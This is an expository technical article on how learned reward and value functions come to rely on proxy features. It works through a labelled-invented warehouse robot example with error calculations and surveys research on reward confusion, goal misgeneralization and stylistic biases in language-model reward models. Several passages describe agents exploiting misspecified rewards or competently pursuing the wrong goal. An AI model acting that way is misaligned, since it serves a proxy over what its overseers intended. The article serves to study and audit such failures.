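# Feature proxies in learned reward and value functions: predicting the errors, auditing the features and finding the rare failures

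## Reward functions, value functions and the features they share

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. For simple tasks, an engineer can write down the rule that assigns the rewards. For most real tasks nobody can write that rule completely, so engineers train a second program, called a learned reward function, to estimate it from human judgements or demonstrations. This function has to score situations that were not in its training data. It does so using features, which are quantities that many situations share, such as the reading of a distance sensor or the length of an answer. A feature proxy is a feature that was correlated with something important in the training data and that the function learned to score in its place. A function that relies on a feature proxy is right in nearly all situations, and its errors are concentrated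 in the uncommon ones where the feature doesn't track the important thing.

### States, rewards and values

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates the field's basic vocabulary with an office robot that collects empty drinks cans. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which in their simplified example is just the battery level, high or low. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, such as "search for cans when the battery is high, go back to the charger when it is low". The reward is a single number that the agent receives at each step. The robot gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

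Rewards that lie further off usually count for less, which is what discounting means. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k − 1. With γ = 0.9, a can that the robot will pick up at the third step from now is worth 0.81. The discounted total is the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A value function estimates the expected return from a state if the agent follows a particular policy from there on. A state's reward and value can differ a good deal. Sutton and Barto give the example of a five-by-five grid in which any move from one square, A, gives a reward of 10 but sends the agent near the bottom edge, where each attempt to leave the grid gives a reward of −1. For an agent that moves at random, with γ = 0.9, square A has a value of 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward. Square B gives a reward of only 5 but has a value of 5.3, because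 it leads to a square with a positive value. Engineers call a value function the critic when it trains alongside a policy and guides it.

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements or demonstrations, that scores how good a state or a response is. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far; *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) defines it as the query followed by the completed reasoning steps. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines the reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. For example, a clear answer to a question about baking might get 1.7 and a muddled one 0.2.

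A learned reward function is typically trained on comparisons, in which a person looks at two runs of behaviour and picks the better one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses a common rule for turning scores into choices. If the model gives run A a total reward of a and run B a total of b, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), which is one half when the totals are equal. Training adjusts the model until its predicted probabilities fit the choices people made.

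In language models, a reward model and a value function can look almost the same, since both may assign a number to every token (a word or piece of a word). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes them by what the number predicts and where the training targets come from. A value function predicts the reward still to come, and its targets usually come from text produced by the current policy. The targets therefore change with the policy, and a value function that was accurate for an earlier policy can be wrong for the current one even if the reward function has not changed.

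### Why states have to share features

A value function for tic-tac-toe can be a table with one number for each board position, and correcting one entry doesn't change the others. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto point out that a robot's camera could produce far more possible images than there are atoms in the universe. No table could hold a value for every image. Even if one could, it would be of little use to an agent, because almost every state the agent met would be new and its entry would be blank.

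So the function has to work from a limited number of features. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum,

v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + w_d x_d(s),

where each x is the value of one feature in state s and each w is a weight that training adjusts. For a mobile robot, Sutton and Barto suggest features for its location, its remaining battery charge and its recent sonar readings. All the features from which a function computes its output make up its feature set. A neural network forms many of its features itself, in its inner layers, but it too has far fewer weights than there are states.

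A single update shows the effect of sharing features. When the value estimate is a weighted sum of features, the standard rule changes each weight by the step size times the gap between the observed return and the current estimate, times the feature's value. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a feature that equals 1 when the battery is low and 0 otherwise, all its weights start at zero, and the step size is 0.1. The robot's battery runs out in the loading bay, and the return is −3. The low-battery weight drops from 0 to −0.3, which lowers the estimate for every low-battery state by 0.3. This is useful because the robot can learn that a low battery is bad without running out in every corridor. But the update also lowers the estimate for the low-battery state right next to the charger, even though nothing happened there.

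With far more states than weights, the function cannot be right everywhere, and greater accuracy in one state costs accuracy in others. Somebody has to decide which states count most. The usual answer is to weight the squared error in each state by how often the state occurs:

average error = Σ μ(s) × [true value of s − estimated value of s]²

Here μ(s) is the reference distribution, which is how often each state occurs in the data, or under the policy, on which the function was trained or checked. The choice of μ determines which states have larger errors. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent starts in the middle of a line of 1,000 states and wanders at random, with a reward of −1 for leaving at the left end and +1 for leaving at the right. Each block of 100 neighbouring states shares a single estimated value. In the leftmost block, state 100 has more than three times the weight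 of state 1, so the shared value is shifted towards the true value of state 100. Even when training works correctly, minimising the average error requires a larger error at the rarer state.

A reward or value function cannot respond to an aspect of the state that none of its features vary with, however much data it is trained on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that, for language models, people give feedback on only a very small subset of possible pairs of context and output, so the reward model has to extrapolate to nearly everything it later scores.

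### Proxy features and discordant cases

A safety property is a fact about a state that ought to change its score, such as a person standing within reach of a machine. A proxy feature accompanies the safety property in training, and the learned function scores it instead. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapts a driving example from earlier work. Whenever a human driver brakes, a brake indicator lights up on the dashboard. A reward model that learns from such drives may reward braking when the indicator is on. The light accompanies good braking in every recorded drive but is never the reason for braking, so a car trained on that reward would probably be unsafe.

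Chen and colleagues call this reward confusion. In their general description, the true reward depends on a feature z₁ and not on z₂, but the two are highly correlated in the training data, and the learner wrongly attributes some of the reward to z₂. The comparison rule above shows why more labels of the same sort do not help. If z₁ and z₂ rise and fall together in every pair that people judge, a model that scores z₁ and a model that scores z₂ predict the same choices, so the labels cannot distinguish the two models. Which feature the learner uses then depends on its own bias, for example towards the feature that is easier to compute.

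In one of Chen and colleagues' test tasks, an agent carries a glass of water across a grid to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. When the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. But the agent can make the water settle by stopping anywhere. Stopping in the wrong square produces a discordant case, a state in which the proxy feature disagrees with the safety property (or, here, the property that ought to count). Discordant cases cause harm when they occur after training, but during training they are the only evidence that can distinguish the two features. Chen and colleagues therefore built a variant with randomly appearing obstacles, which sometimes stop the agent away from the goal, where the water still settles.

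In reward models for language models, the familiar proxies are stylistic. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting, verbosity and markers of confidence among the cues that these models favour over real quality. A short correct answer paired with a long, confident wrong one is a discordant case.

A learned function can rely on the wrong feature and still pass every check on ordinary data. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on a small grid where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block, which it then covers. They trained the model on the true rewards, so noisy human labels cannot explain its error. Its output closely matched the true reward on ordinary transitions, but it had learned to detect the absence of a visible goal block. When the researchers removed the block altogether, the model returned a value close to 1, even though the agent had not reached a goal.

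The researchers next tried an environment with two goal blocks on the grid. The model's outputs were plainly wrong, yet agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. They then describe a case in which the errors would matter a great deal. The environment contains an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would head straight for the object and earn no true reward. Whether a proxy feature causes harm therefore depends on which discordant cases can occur and whether the policy can reach them. A large scoring error confined to states that rarely or never appear in training is a rare-case failure.

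### Three faults that look alike from outside

A warehouse robot drives close past a person crouching between two shelves. At least three different faults could have caused this bad manoeuvre, and an observer has only the manoeuvre to go on.

In a reward fault, the reward model scores the wrong thing. It deducts nothing for the manoeuvre because none of its input features distinguish this aisle from an empty one. The rest of the system may still work correctly, with the value function accurately predicting the faulty reward and the policy obtaining it.

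In a value fault, the reward model is correct and would deduct the full penalty once the robot was beside the person. But the value function scores the route from several steps away and gives the aisle a high value, and the policy follows that estimate.

In a policy fault, the reward and value scores are both right, but the robot still enters the aisle. It has learned a habit, such as always taking the shortest route, that earned reward throughout training but does not earn it here. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal even when the reward function is perfectly specified. The paper distinguishes this from incompetence, where the agent fails to do anything sensible. In its experiment on the video game CoinRun, the critic and the policy had learned different proxies.

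Watching the robot will not show which fault it has. Researchers commonly judge a learned reward by the behaviour of a policy trained on it, but Michaud and colleagues point out that bad behaviour may come from a failure in either the reward or the policy training. An auditor can learn more from the numbers inside the system, starting with the reward model's score for the bad manoeuvre. Langosco and colleagues observe that behaviour due to a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, whereas a policy with the wrong goal scores poorly on it. If the score is low, as it should be, the auditor can then compare the value function's prediction for a state leading up to the manoeuvre with the average return from runs that start in that state. A prediction well above the average points to a value fault. If the two are close, the fault is more likely in the policy. The average only becomes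 reliable over many runs, and such states are rare, so somebody usually has to set them up on purpose.

In practice, the three faults are harder to separate, and one system can have all of them at once. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies language-model agents that learned to choose tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, based on superficial cues in the prompt instead of what the task needed. Adding a reward for using tools only when necessary removed the habit without hurting performance, which suggests that this apparent policy fault was possible because the original reward did not discourage unnecessary tool use.

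Inspecting the scoring functions before the policy still has advantages. A reward fault surely takes the least effort to find before any policy has trained on it. Michaud and colleagues also argue that an objective is often simpler than the means of achieving it: a passenger can know that a driver will take them to the airport without being able to predict a single turn. They expect this difference in complexity to grow as agents become more capable, though they have not measured it. They grant that policies need inspecting too, since imperfect training introduces failures of its own.

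### The warehouse example

This example and its counts are invented. A robot shares a warehouse floor with staff, and the floor has marked walkways for them. The robot's operators have logged 10,000 states. The safety property is "person within a metre" of the robot, and the true penalty is 10 when it holds and 0 otherwise. The reward model has one input feature, "on a marked walkway", which describes the robot's position.

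| | Person within a metre | Nobody within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a marked walkway | 1,980 | 20 |
| Robot off the walkways | 8 | 7,992 |

A learned function can easily pick up the walkway feature because staff use the walkways, so a robot on a walkway nearly always has someone beside it, and a robot elsewhere nearly always has nobody nearby. The discordant cases are the 20 states on an empty walkway, perhaps before the morning shift, and the 8 in which someone has stepped off the walkway to pick up a fallen box. A function that scores the walkway will slow the robot down needlessly in the 20 and, more seriously, miss a person in the 8. The table also requires a record of whether a person was present in each state, which real logs often lack.

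With counts like these, an audit can start before anyone runs the robot. The auditor first predicts the error, using a short formula that gives the penalty the function will learn for each row of the table, and therefore its error in each cell. The auditor then checks whether the feature set contains anything that could register a person off the walkway. If it does not, further training on the same features cannot help. Next, the auditor tests the features, changing one property at a time to measure what the score responds to, and looks for proxies that nobody thought to list. The auditor then searches for rare failures and estimates how often they occur. This usually takes the most effort, but it goes faster once the tests have shown where to look. Repair comes after these steps because the right remedy depends on whether a feature is missing or is present but ignored. The decision whether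 to use the function comes last and must be based on new measurements of the repaired version.

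## Calculating the error when a feature stands in for a safety property

The counts in the warehouse table are enough to predict what a reward model will learn. Suppose every logged state is labelled with its true reward, which is −10 if a person is within a metre and 0 otherwise, and training minimises the average squared error. The model's only input is whether the robot is on a marked walkway, so it can produce only two scores, one for all 2,000 walkway states and one for all 8,000 states off the walkways.

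### The model learns an average

Take the walkway states first. The model has to give them all the same score, c. If m is the mean of their true rewards, then

average squared error = variance of the true rewards + (m − c)²

The choice of c has no effect on the variance, and the second term is zero when c = m. The best score for the group is therefore its mean reward, and the same holds for any group of states with identical feature values. Write h(s) = 1 if the safety property holds in state s and h(s) = 0 if it doesn't. Let C be the penalty, and let P(h = 1 | x) be the share of training states with feature values x in which the property holds. A model flexible enough to score each group separately will learn

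predicted reward = −C × P(h = 1 | x)

The true reward is −C × h(s). Subtracting it from the prediction gives

error in state s = C × [h(s) − P(h = 1 | x)]

The error is the penalty times the gap between the property and its average. A positive error means the model misses part of a penalty, and a negative one means it penalises a safe state.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. In the paper's terms, hidden context is anything that affects people's judgements but is not an input to the model. For the warehouse model, the presence of a person is hidden context. The paper shows that least-squares regression converges to the average score over the hidden context.

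The property holds in 1,980 of the 2,000 states on the walkways, a share of 0.99, so the model predicts −9.9 there. It holds in 8 of the 8,000 states off the walkways, a share of 0.001, so the model predicts −0.01.

| State | Count | True reward | Predicted reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a walkway, person near | 1,980 | −10 | −9.9 | +0.1 |
| On a walkway, nobody near | 20 | 0 | −9.9 | −9.9 |
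| Off the walkways, person near | 8 | −10 | −0.01 | +9.99 |
| Off the walkways, nobody near | 7,992 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

The model misses 9.99 points of the 10-point penalty for a person who has stepped off the walkway. It also penalises an empty walkway as heavily as a busy one, so a robot that follows these scores will take long detours before the morning shift. The detours are less serious than the missing penalty but easier to notice. An operator who responds to them by halving the walkway penalty will also halve it in the 1,980 states where someone is on the walkway.

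Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help, because even ten million states would produce the same two predictions. If staff kept to the walkways more strictly, the error would be slightly larger. With a person in only one of the 8,000 off-walkway states, the model would predict −0.00125 and miss almost the full penalty. A value function trained on these rewards has the same error and can spread it to earlier states when it learns from its own estimates.

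### The same result as omitted-variable bias

Statisticians know this problem as omitted-variable bias. Suppose the true reward is

r = a + bx + cz

where x is 1 on a walkway and 0 elsewhere, and z is 1 when a person is near and 0 otherwise. An analyst who has no record of z regresses r on x alone. If z averages d + fx, substituting it into the first equation gives

r = (a + cd) + (b + cf)x, on average

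The regression therefore estimates b + cf when the analyst wanted b. The bias, cf, is the effect of the missing variable times the strength of its association with the visible one, and it disappears only if c or f is zero.

In the warehouse, a and b are both zero because the walkway itself does no harm. The person's effect, c, is −10. The share of states with a person rises from 0.001 off the walkways to 0.99 on them, so d is 0.001 and f is 0.989. The learned weight on the walkway is −9.89, and all of it is bias. If the walkways also had a smoother floor, worth 1 point to the robot, the learned weight would be −8.89. Nobody could tell from that number alone that it combined a real benefit of 1 from the floor with a bias of −9.89 from the person's effect.

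Work on language models describes the same confusion. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) explains that a standard reward model estimates the total effect of a response on the score, so it cannot separate the effect of content from that of spurious features such as length. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) says that if many of the better responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, training may raise the weight of those features everywhere, including on prompts where they are irrelevant, which is the same kind of error as the penalty on empty walkways.

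### Why the average error looks good

The variance of the true rewards over all 10,000 states is 15.93 and the model's average squared error is 0.278, so the model explains about 98% of the variance. The square root of that error, the root-mean-square error, is 0.53 on a 10-point scale. Most engineers would probably accept a model with these figures, but the 28 discordant cases make up 0.28% of the log and account for more than 99% of the squared error.

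A short calculation shows how much an average can conceal. The average squared error is a sum over states of probability times squared error, and no term in the sum is negative. If a state has probability p and error e, then p × e² cannot exceed the whole sum. Therefore

|e| ≤ root-mean-square error / √p

A state's error reaches this limit if every other state has zero error. The eight off-walkway states with a person share one error and have a combined probability of 0.0008, so their limit is 0.53 / 0.028, or about 18.6. That is more than the entire penalty, so the average error does not rule out a complete failure there. To guarantee an error below 1 point in those states from the average alone, an auditor would need a root-mean-square error below 0.028, which means explaining about 99.995% of the variance. The average sets no limit on the error in a state that never occurs in the test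 data.

Accuracy on comparisons is also an average. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on about 52,000 comparisons each. The functions agreed with 93 to 98% of the test comparisons, yet one for a robot that feeds a patient scored moving the spoon behind the patient's head higher than feeding them.

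Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a way to detect missing features. Their reward model outputs a distribution of possible scores for each response, and from these distributions they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible features explain. They tested it on a dataset that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without telling the model which were which. One version of the model had an r² of 0.53 on the mixed data, compared with 0.89 on the helpfulness comparisons alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness ones.

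This is a useful warning when the missing feature affects much of the data, but it would probably fail in the warehouse, where the regression's r² is 0.98. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend examining individual cases with a wide spread of scores. In the warehouse, the standard deviation of the true reward is about 1.0 on the walkways and only 0.32 off them, so an auditor who started with the widest spread would check the walkways first and the eight dangerous states last.

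### Learning from comparisons instead of scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons, not from numerical rewards. The rule for turning scores into choices from the previous section is called the Bradley–Terry model. Solving it for the scores gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that people prefer A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, and points out that the zero level of the scores is arbitrary. The model learns only the gaps between scores.

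Suppose somebody compares a random walkway state with a random state on the open floor, always chooses the one with the higher true reward, and tosses a coin when the two are equal. There are four possible combinations:

| On the walkway | On the open floor | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person near | Nobody near | 0.98901 | Open floor |
| Person near | Person near | 0.00099 | Coin toss |
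| Nobody near | Nobody near | 0.00999 | Coin toss |
| Nobody near | Person near | 0.00001 | Walkway |

The open floor wins in the first case and in half of the ties, so its total probability of winning is 0.9945. The learned gap is therefore ln(0.9945 / 0.0055), or about 5.2, compared with 9.89 from regression. Comparisons between two walkway states, or between two open-floor states, don't affect the gap because the model has to give both options the same score.

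The gap is smaller because of the ties. Nearly all the votes for the walkway come from random choices between equally good states, but the model fits them as if the walkway were sometimes better. If people skipped ties, the open floor would win 98,901 times for each win by the walkway, and the gap would rise to 11.5. A small change in the labelling instructions can more than double the apparent penalty. Chen and colleagues let people mark two runs as equally good, which keeps the ties in the data.

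A true penalty of 1,000 would produce the same gap of 5.2, because the person making the choices uses only the order of the rewards. The gap therefore measures how reliably the walkway predicts which state is worse, not the size of the harm.

In the discordant cases, the comparison-trained model is as wrong as the regression. It gives the same score to a person off the walkway and an empty stretch of open floor, so it predicts that people will choose between them at random. Between a person off the walkway and an empty walkway, it assigns a 99.45% probability to people preferring the dangerous state.

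Training on comparisons can also reverse the order of two options. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose one student in five gains 10 points from the information and each of the others loses 1 point through annoyance. The average gain is 1.2 points, so regression would rank mentioning the grant above leaving it out. But four out of five students prefer to leave it out, so a model trained on comparisons scores mentioning it ln 4, or about 1.4 points, lower. Training on comparisons can underweight rare, severe harms in the same way.

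Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order follows each option's Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer it to another option. The learned order matches the order of the average scores if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Safety properties rarely meet that condition, because a hidden danger usually affects some options far more than others. They also prove that no learning method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons.

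The errors can also depend on which pairs the engineers choose. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each option appears in the comparisons. The warehouse model avoids this problem because it has only one gap to fit to one probability, so it can match it exactly. With more features, an auditor has to find out how the engineers selected the pairs in order to predict the errors.

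### When the model can see both the property and the proxy

So far the model has had no way to detect a person. Now give it a detector that reads 1 when somebody is within a metre and 0 otherwise. Let the walkway sensor read 3 on a walkway and 0 elsewhere, and remove the 28 discordant cases from the log, so that the two sensors always agree. The score is a weighted sum of the two readings, and it fits the data perfectly whenever

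detector weight + 3 × walkway weight = −10

Weights of −10 and 0 satisfy this equation, and so do weights of 0 and −3.33. Both pairs fit the data equally well, but only the first gives the right score for a person off the walkway.

More elaborate models have the same difficulty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that preference data alone do not fully determine which features are causal, and it excludes exactly redundant features by assumption. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner can recover the genuine factors without a list of the spurious ones if the human labellers differ enough. The proof assumes that every labeller responds to all the genuine factors and that no spurious factor influences every labeller. If all the labellers favoured long answers, the learner could not distinguish length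 from quality.

Because the data don't determine the weights, the learning method does. Both weights start at zero, and we apply the standard update from the previous section, with a step size of 0.01, to a state with a person on a walkway. The target is −10, so the detector weight moves to −0.1 and the walkway weight moves to −0.3, because the walkway reading is three times as large. The score is now −0.1 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −1. Every later update keeps the weights in the same one-to-three ratio, and training stops when they reach −1 and −3.

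This is the minimum-norm fit, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Its sum is 10, compared with 100 for the solution that uses only the detector. The detector contributes −1 to the score and the walkway contributes −3 × 3 = −9, so the proxy accounts for nine tenths of the penalty. In general, a proxy on k times the scale of the property accounts for k² / (1 + k²) of the penalty. If only one of the two is present after training, the model deducts 1 point for a person off the walkway and 9 points for an empty walkway. Rescaling the walkway sensor to read 1 would split the penalty evenly, but the model would still deduct only 5 of the 10 points for a person off the walkway.

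With the 28 discordant cases put back, only one set of weights fits the data best, −10 on the detector and 0 on the walkway, but training may take a long time to reach it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain why for very wide networks, and the same reasoning applies to weighted sums. The error along each independent combination of features shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the step size, t is the training time and λ measures how much the training data vary along that combination. In the warehouse, λ is about 2.0 for the combination in which the detector and walkway readings rise together, and 0.0025 for the one that distinguishes them, so the model learns the distinction about 800 times more slowly. When the first error has shrunk to a thousandth of its original size, the second is still at 99% of its original size, and the model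 deducts only about 1.1 points for a person off the walkway.

Longer training does not fully solve the problem in the setting that Lim and colleagues analyse. They model the data as clusters, most of which follow the shortcut, and derive the weight of each cluster's feature after training. When the clusters are at distance 1 from the origin, at right angles to each other, and have an average variance of 0.1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.83 and one with 2.5% gets 0.20. The imbalance nearly disappears when the points within each cluster lie very close together, so it depends on the scatter of the data as well as the number of points in each cluster.

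### What changes in deep networks

Deep networks follow these formulas only loosely. A network that reads camera images can use far more than one feature, so it can memorise the eight logged states with a person off the walkway, score each −10, and still apply the off-walkway average to the next person who steps off. Its training error would then be close to zero, and the calculated error would appear only on new states.

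It is also harder to predict which of two informative features a model will rely on when the model is a network rather than a weighted sum. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They created datasets with two features and made one more available by scaling it up. Networks with nonlinear layers were biased toward the more available feature, sometimes even when it was less predictive, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks.

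Linear models showed little such bias. The two features in these datasets were only partly correlated, so the data favoured one linear solution. This is consistent with the nine-tenths split, which arises when the features always agree and many solutions fit equally well.

The amount of data affects the choice too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible:

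total length = bits to describe the model + N × bits per label given the model

Here N is the number of training examples. A complicated feature takes more bits to describe but saves bits on every label, so it makes the total description shorter once N is large enough. In the warehouse, knowing only the walkway feature leaves about 0.025 bits of uncertainty per state about whether the penalty applies, or 253 bits over the whole log. An ideal compressor would use a person detector only if its description were less than 253 bits longer than the walkway rule's, and the description of a detector learned from raw camera images could easily be longer than that. If the walkway and person features always matched, the detector would save no bits, and no amount of data would make the compressor switch to it.

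Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch between features had a correlation of 0.976 with the sizes at which networks actually switched. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump. In one case, more data did harm, because networks that had correctly relied on the digit's shape with moderate amounts of data learned to exploit the watermarks, which were complicated but more predictive in training.

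Architecture also makes a difference. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained Transformers (the usual architecture for language models) and simpler multi-layer networks on strings of bits. Each feature depended on whether a hidden half of its bits contained an odd number of ones, which is harder to learn for longer strings. The Transformers did better with unreliable features, and the simpler networks did better with features that used longer strings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

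Paren also combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one that was always right. When the reliable feature was 10 bits or longer, both architectures fitted about 99.9% of the 8,000 training examples but generally struggled to use that feature.

Some evidence suggests that networks learn more than the simplest feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines a 2020 experiment in which each input combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, and either half was enough to predict the label. The original researchers found that the networks ignored the photographs, even with larger models and several kinds of extra training. The newer paper finds that the strongest components of the networks' weights do respond to the photographs. A network may therefore learn a feature without its output depending on it, and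 an auditor of a reward model mainly needs to know whether the output depends on the feature.

Models with the same architecture and training data can still prefer different features. Chen and colleagues trained each of their reward learners from five random starting points, and the differences in performance between methods came mainly from how many of the five runs learned the spurious goal. An auditor therefore has to measure the feature preference of the specific model that will be deployed.

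## How the error spreads through a learned value function

The calculations so far treated each state separately. A value function also predicts what happens later, and it is usually trained on targets that include its own predictions. An error in one state can therefore spread to other states that share its features and to states that come before it.

### Temporal-difference learning, one step at a time

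Suppose the robot moves from state s to state s′ and receives a reward r. One way to train the value function is to wait until the run ends, add up the discounted rewards and use that actual return as the target for s. This is Monte Carlo learning. Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. After a single move it forms the target

target = r + γ × v(s′)

which adds the function's own discounted estimate for the next state to the reward just received. Using an estimate inside a target is called bootstrapping. The gap between the target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference error:

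δ = r + γ × v(s′) − v(s)

Bhandari, Russo and Singal (2018), in *A Finite Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning With Linear Function Approximation*, write out the simplest version, TD(0), for a value function that is a weighted sum of features. The rule is the weight update from the first section, with step size α, except that δ replaces the gap between the observed return and the estimate:

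new wᵢ = wᵢ + α × δ × xᵢ(s)

Suppose the robot moves from a corridor, which the value function scores at −1, to an aisle, which it scores at −4. The reward for the move is 0, the discount rate is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. The target is −3.6, so δ is −2.6, and the weight of a feature that equals 1 in the corridor falls by 0.26. This lowers the corridor's score although nothing bad has happened to the robot there. If the −4 was a mistake, the update has passed part of that error to the corridor's score.

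Bhandari and colleagues point out that the target depends on the weights being trained, so the updates, unlike those in ordinary regression, do not generally follow the gradient of any fixed error measure. This makes it harder to prove that the updates converge.

### States that share features share updates

After an update in state s, the score of any other state u changes too:

change in v(u) = α × δ × [x₁(s)x₁(u) + x₂(s)x₂(u) + … + x_d(s)x_d(u)]

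The sum in brackets is the overlap between the features of the two states. The update's effect on u is proportional to this overlap, whether or not the two states are related. Researchers call this effect interference.

In this example, the warehouse function has two features, a constant that equals 1 in every state and a walkway feature that equals 1 on a walkway and 0 elsewhere. An open-floor state therefore has an overlap of 1 with every state, and two walkway states have an overlap of 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each logged state as the last step of a run, so its target is its true reward. The weights start at the regression values from the previous section, −0.01 for the constant and −9.89 for the walkway feature.

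The robot now meets someone who has stepped off the walkway. The true reward is −10 and the estimate is −0.01, so δ is −9.99. With a step size of 0.1, the constant's weight falls by 0.999, which lowers the score of every state in the warehouse by about 1. The score for a walkway goes from −9.9 to −10.9, although the robot has learned nothing new about walkways.

For each such person, the log contains 999 open-floor states with nobody near. Each has a target of 0 and moves the open-floor score a tenth of the way back to 0. If we ignore the walkway states in between, 22 of these states remove nine tenths of the change, and 44 leave less than 1% of it. By the time the robot meets the next person off the walkway, the function is again missing the whole penalty. Averaged over the full cycle, the open-floor score is −0.01, as in the regression.

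The timing of an audit matters because a copy of the function saved just after a near miss looks more cautious everywhere, but still gives a person off the walkway the same score as empty floor. A smaller step size would smooth out these swings without changing the average.

If the features included a person detector, the update after the near miss would lower the detector's weight as well as the constant's. The 999 empty-floor states would then restore the constant's weight but leave the detector's unchanged, because its reading in those states is 0. The robot would therefore retain what it learned from one near miss until the next.

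### How an error travels backwards

Suppose the critic misses 9.99 points of penalty in a state beside the shelves where someone is crouching. The robot starts in the loading bay, three steps away, and has a probability of 0.2 of ending up in that state. Assume that the critic can tell the earlier states apart and makes no other mistakes. One step before the shelves, the target is too high by 0.2 × 0.9 × 9.99, or about 1.80. That state's score rises to match the target, so two steps before the shelves the error is 0.9 × 1.80, or 1.62. In the loading bay it is 1.46. In general,

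error at the start = γᵏ × probability of reaching the state × error in the state

where k is the number of steps. An error of 1.46 is small compared with the penalty, but it is enough to change the route. Suppose the robot could avoid the aisle by a detour that costs 1 point. The detour is the better choice, because the aisle has an expected penalty of 1.46 from the loading bay. The critic counts almost none of that penalty, so it rates the aisle higher.

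Monte Carlo learning would avoid this if the reward model is right and only the critic fails to register the person. The actual returns from the loading bay would then include the penalty, so the loading bay would get a correct score even though the state beside the shelves still had a wrong one. If the reward model never deducts the penalty, the returns don't include it either, and both methods arrive at the same 1.46.

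### What the error bound guarantees

There is a limit to how much bootstrapping can add to the average error. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that, for a weighted sum of features, temporal-difference learning converges and its final error satisfies

final error ≤ [(1 − λγ) / (1 − γ)] × smallest possible error

Both errors are root-mean-square errors, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. The smallest possible error is the error of the best weighted sum of the same features. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the target uses observed rewards before it relies on an estimate. TD(0) uses λ = 0, and λ = 1 corresponds to learning from complete returns.

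For TD(0) the constant is 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 at a discount rate of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Bhandari and colleagues give a sharper constant, 1 / √(1 − γ²), which is about 2.3 and 7.1 at the same discount rates. Looking further ahead also lowers the constant. With λ and γ both at 0.9, even the looser formula gives 1.9.

If some weighted sum of the features equals the true value in every state, the smallest possible error is zero, so the bound guarantees that temporal-difference learning finds that sum. When a feature is missing, the bound still permits large errors in rare states because, as the previous section explained, the error in a state of probability p can be as large as the average error divided by √p. Suppose the best weighted sum for the warehouse has a root-mean-square error of 0.53. At a discount rate of 0.9, the sharper bound limits the error of temporal-difference learning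 to 1.21. The eight states with a person off the walkway have a combined probability of 0.0008, so their error could be as large as 43 points, more than four times the penalty.

Van Roy, in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, studies functions that assign one constant to each block of states. He finds that his bounds on performance loss improve when states are weighted by how often the resulting policy visits them. But these bounds concern overall performance, and a state that the policy almost never visits contributes almost nothing to that.

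An engineer might respond by training the function on the eight dangerous states far more often than they occur. This is safe enough with ordinary regression but can be a serious mistake with TD(0), because the proof of convergence requires states to occur in training as often as they do under the policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy report that for any other set of frequencies there is some environment and some set of features for which the weights diverge. Oversampling may still work, but the bound no longer applies. They also constructed a nonlinear function, which they describe as somewhat contrived, for which the estimates diverge even with the right frequencies. They left open whether ordinary neural networks can fail in the same way.

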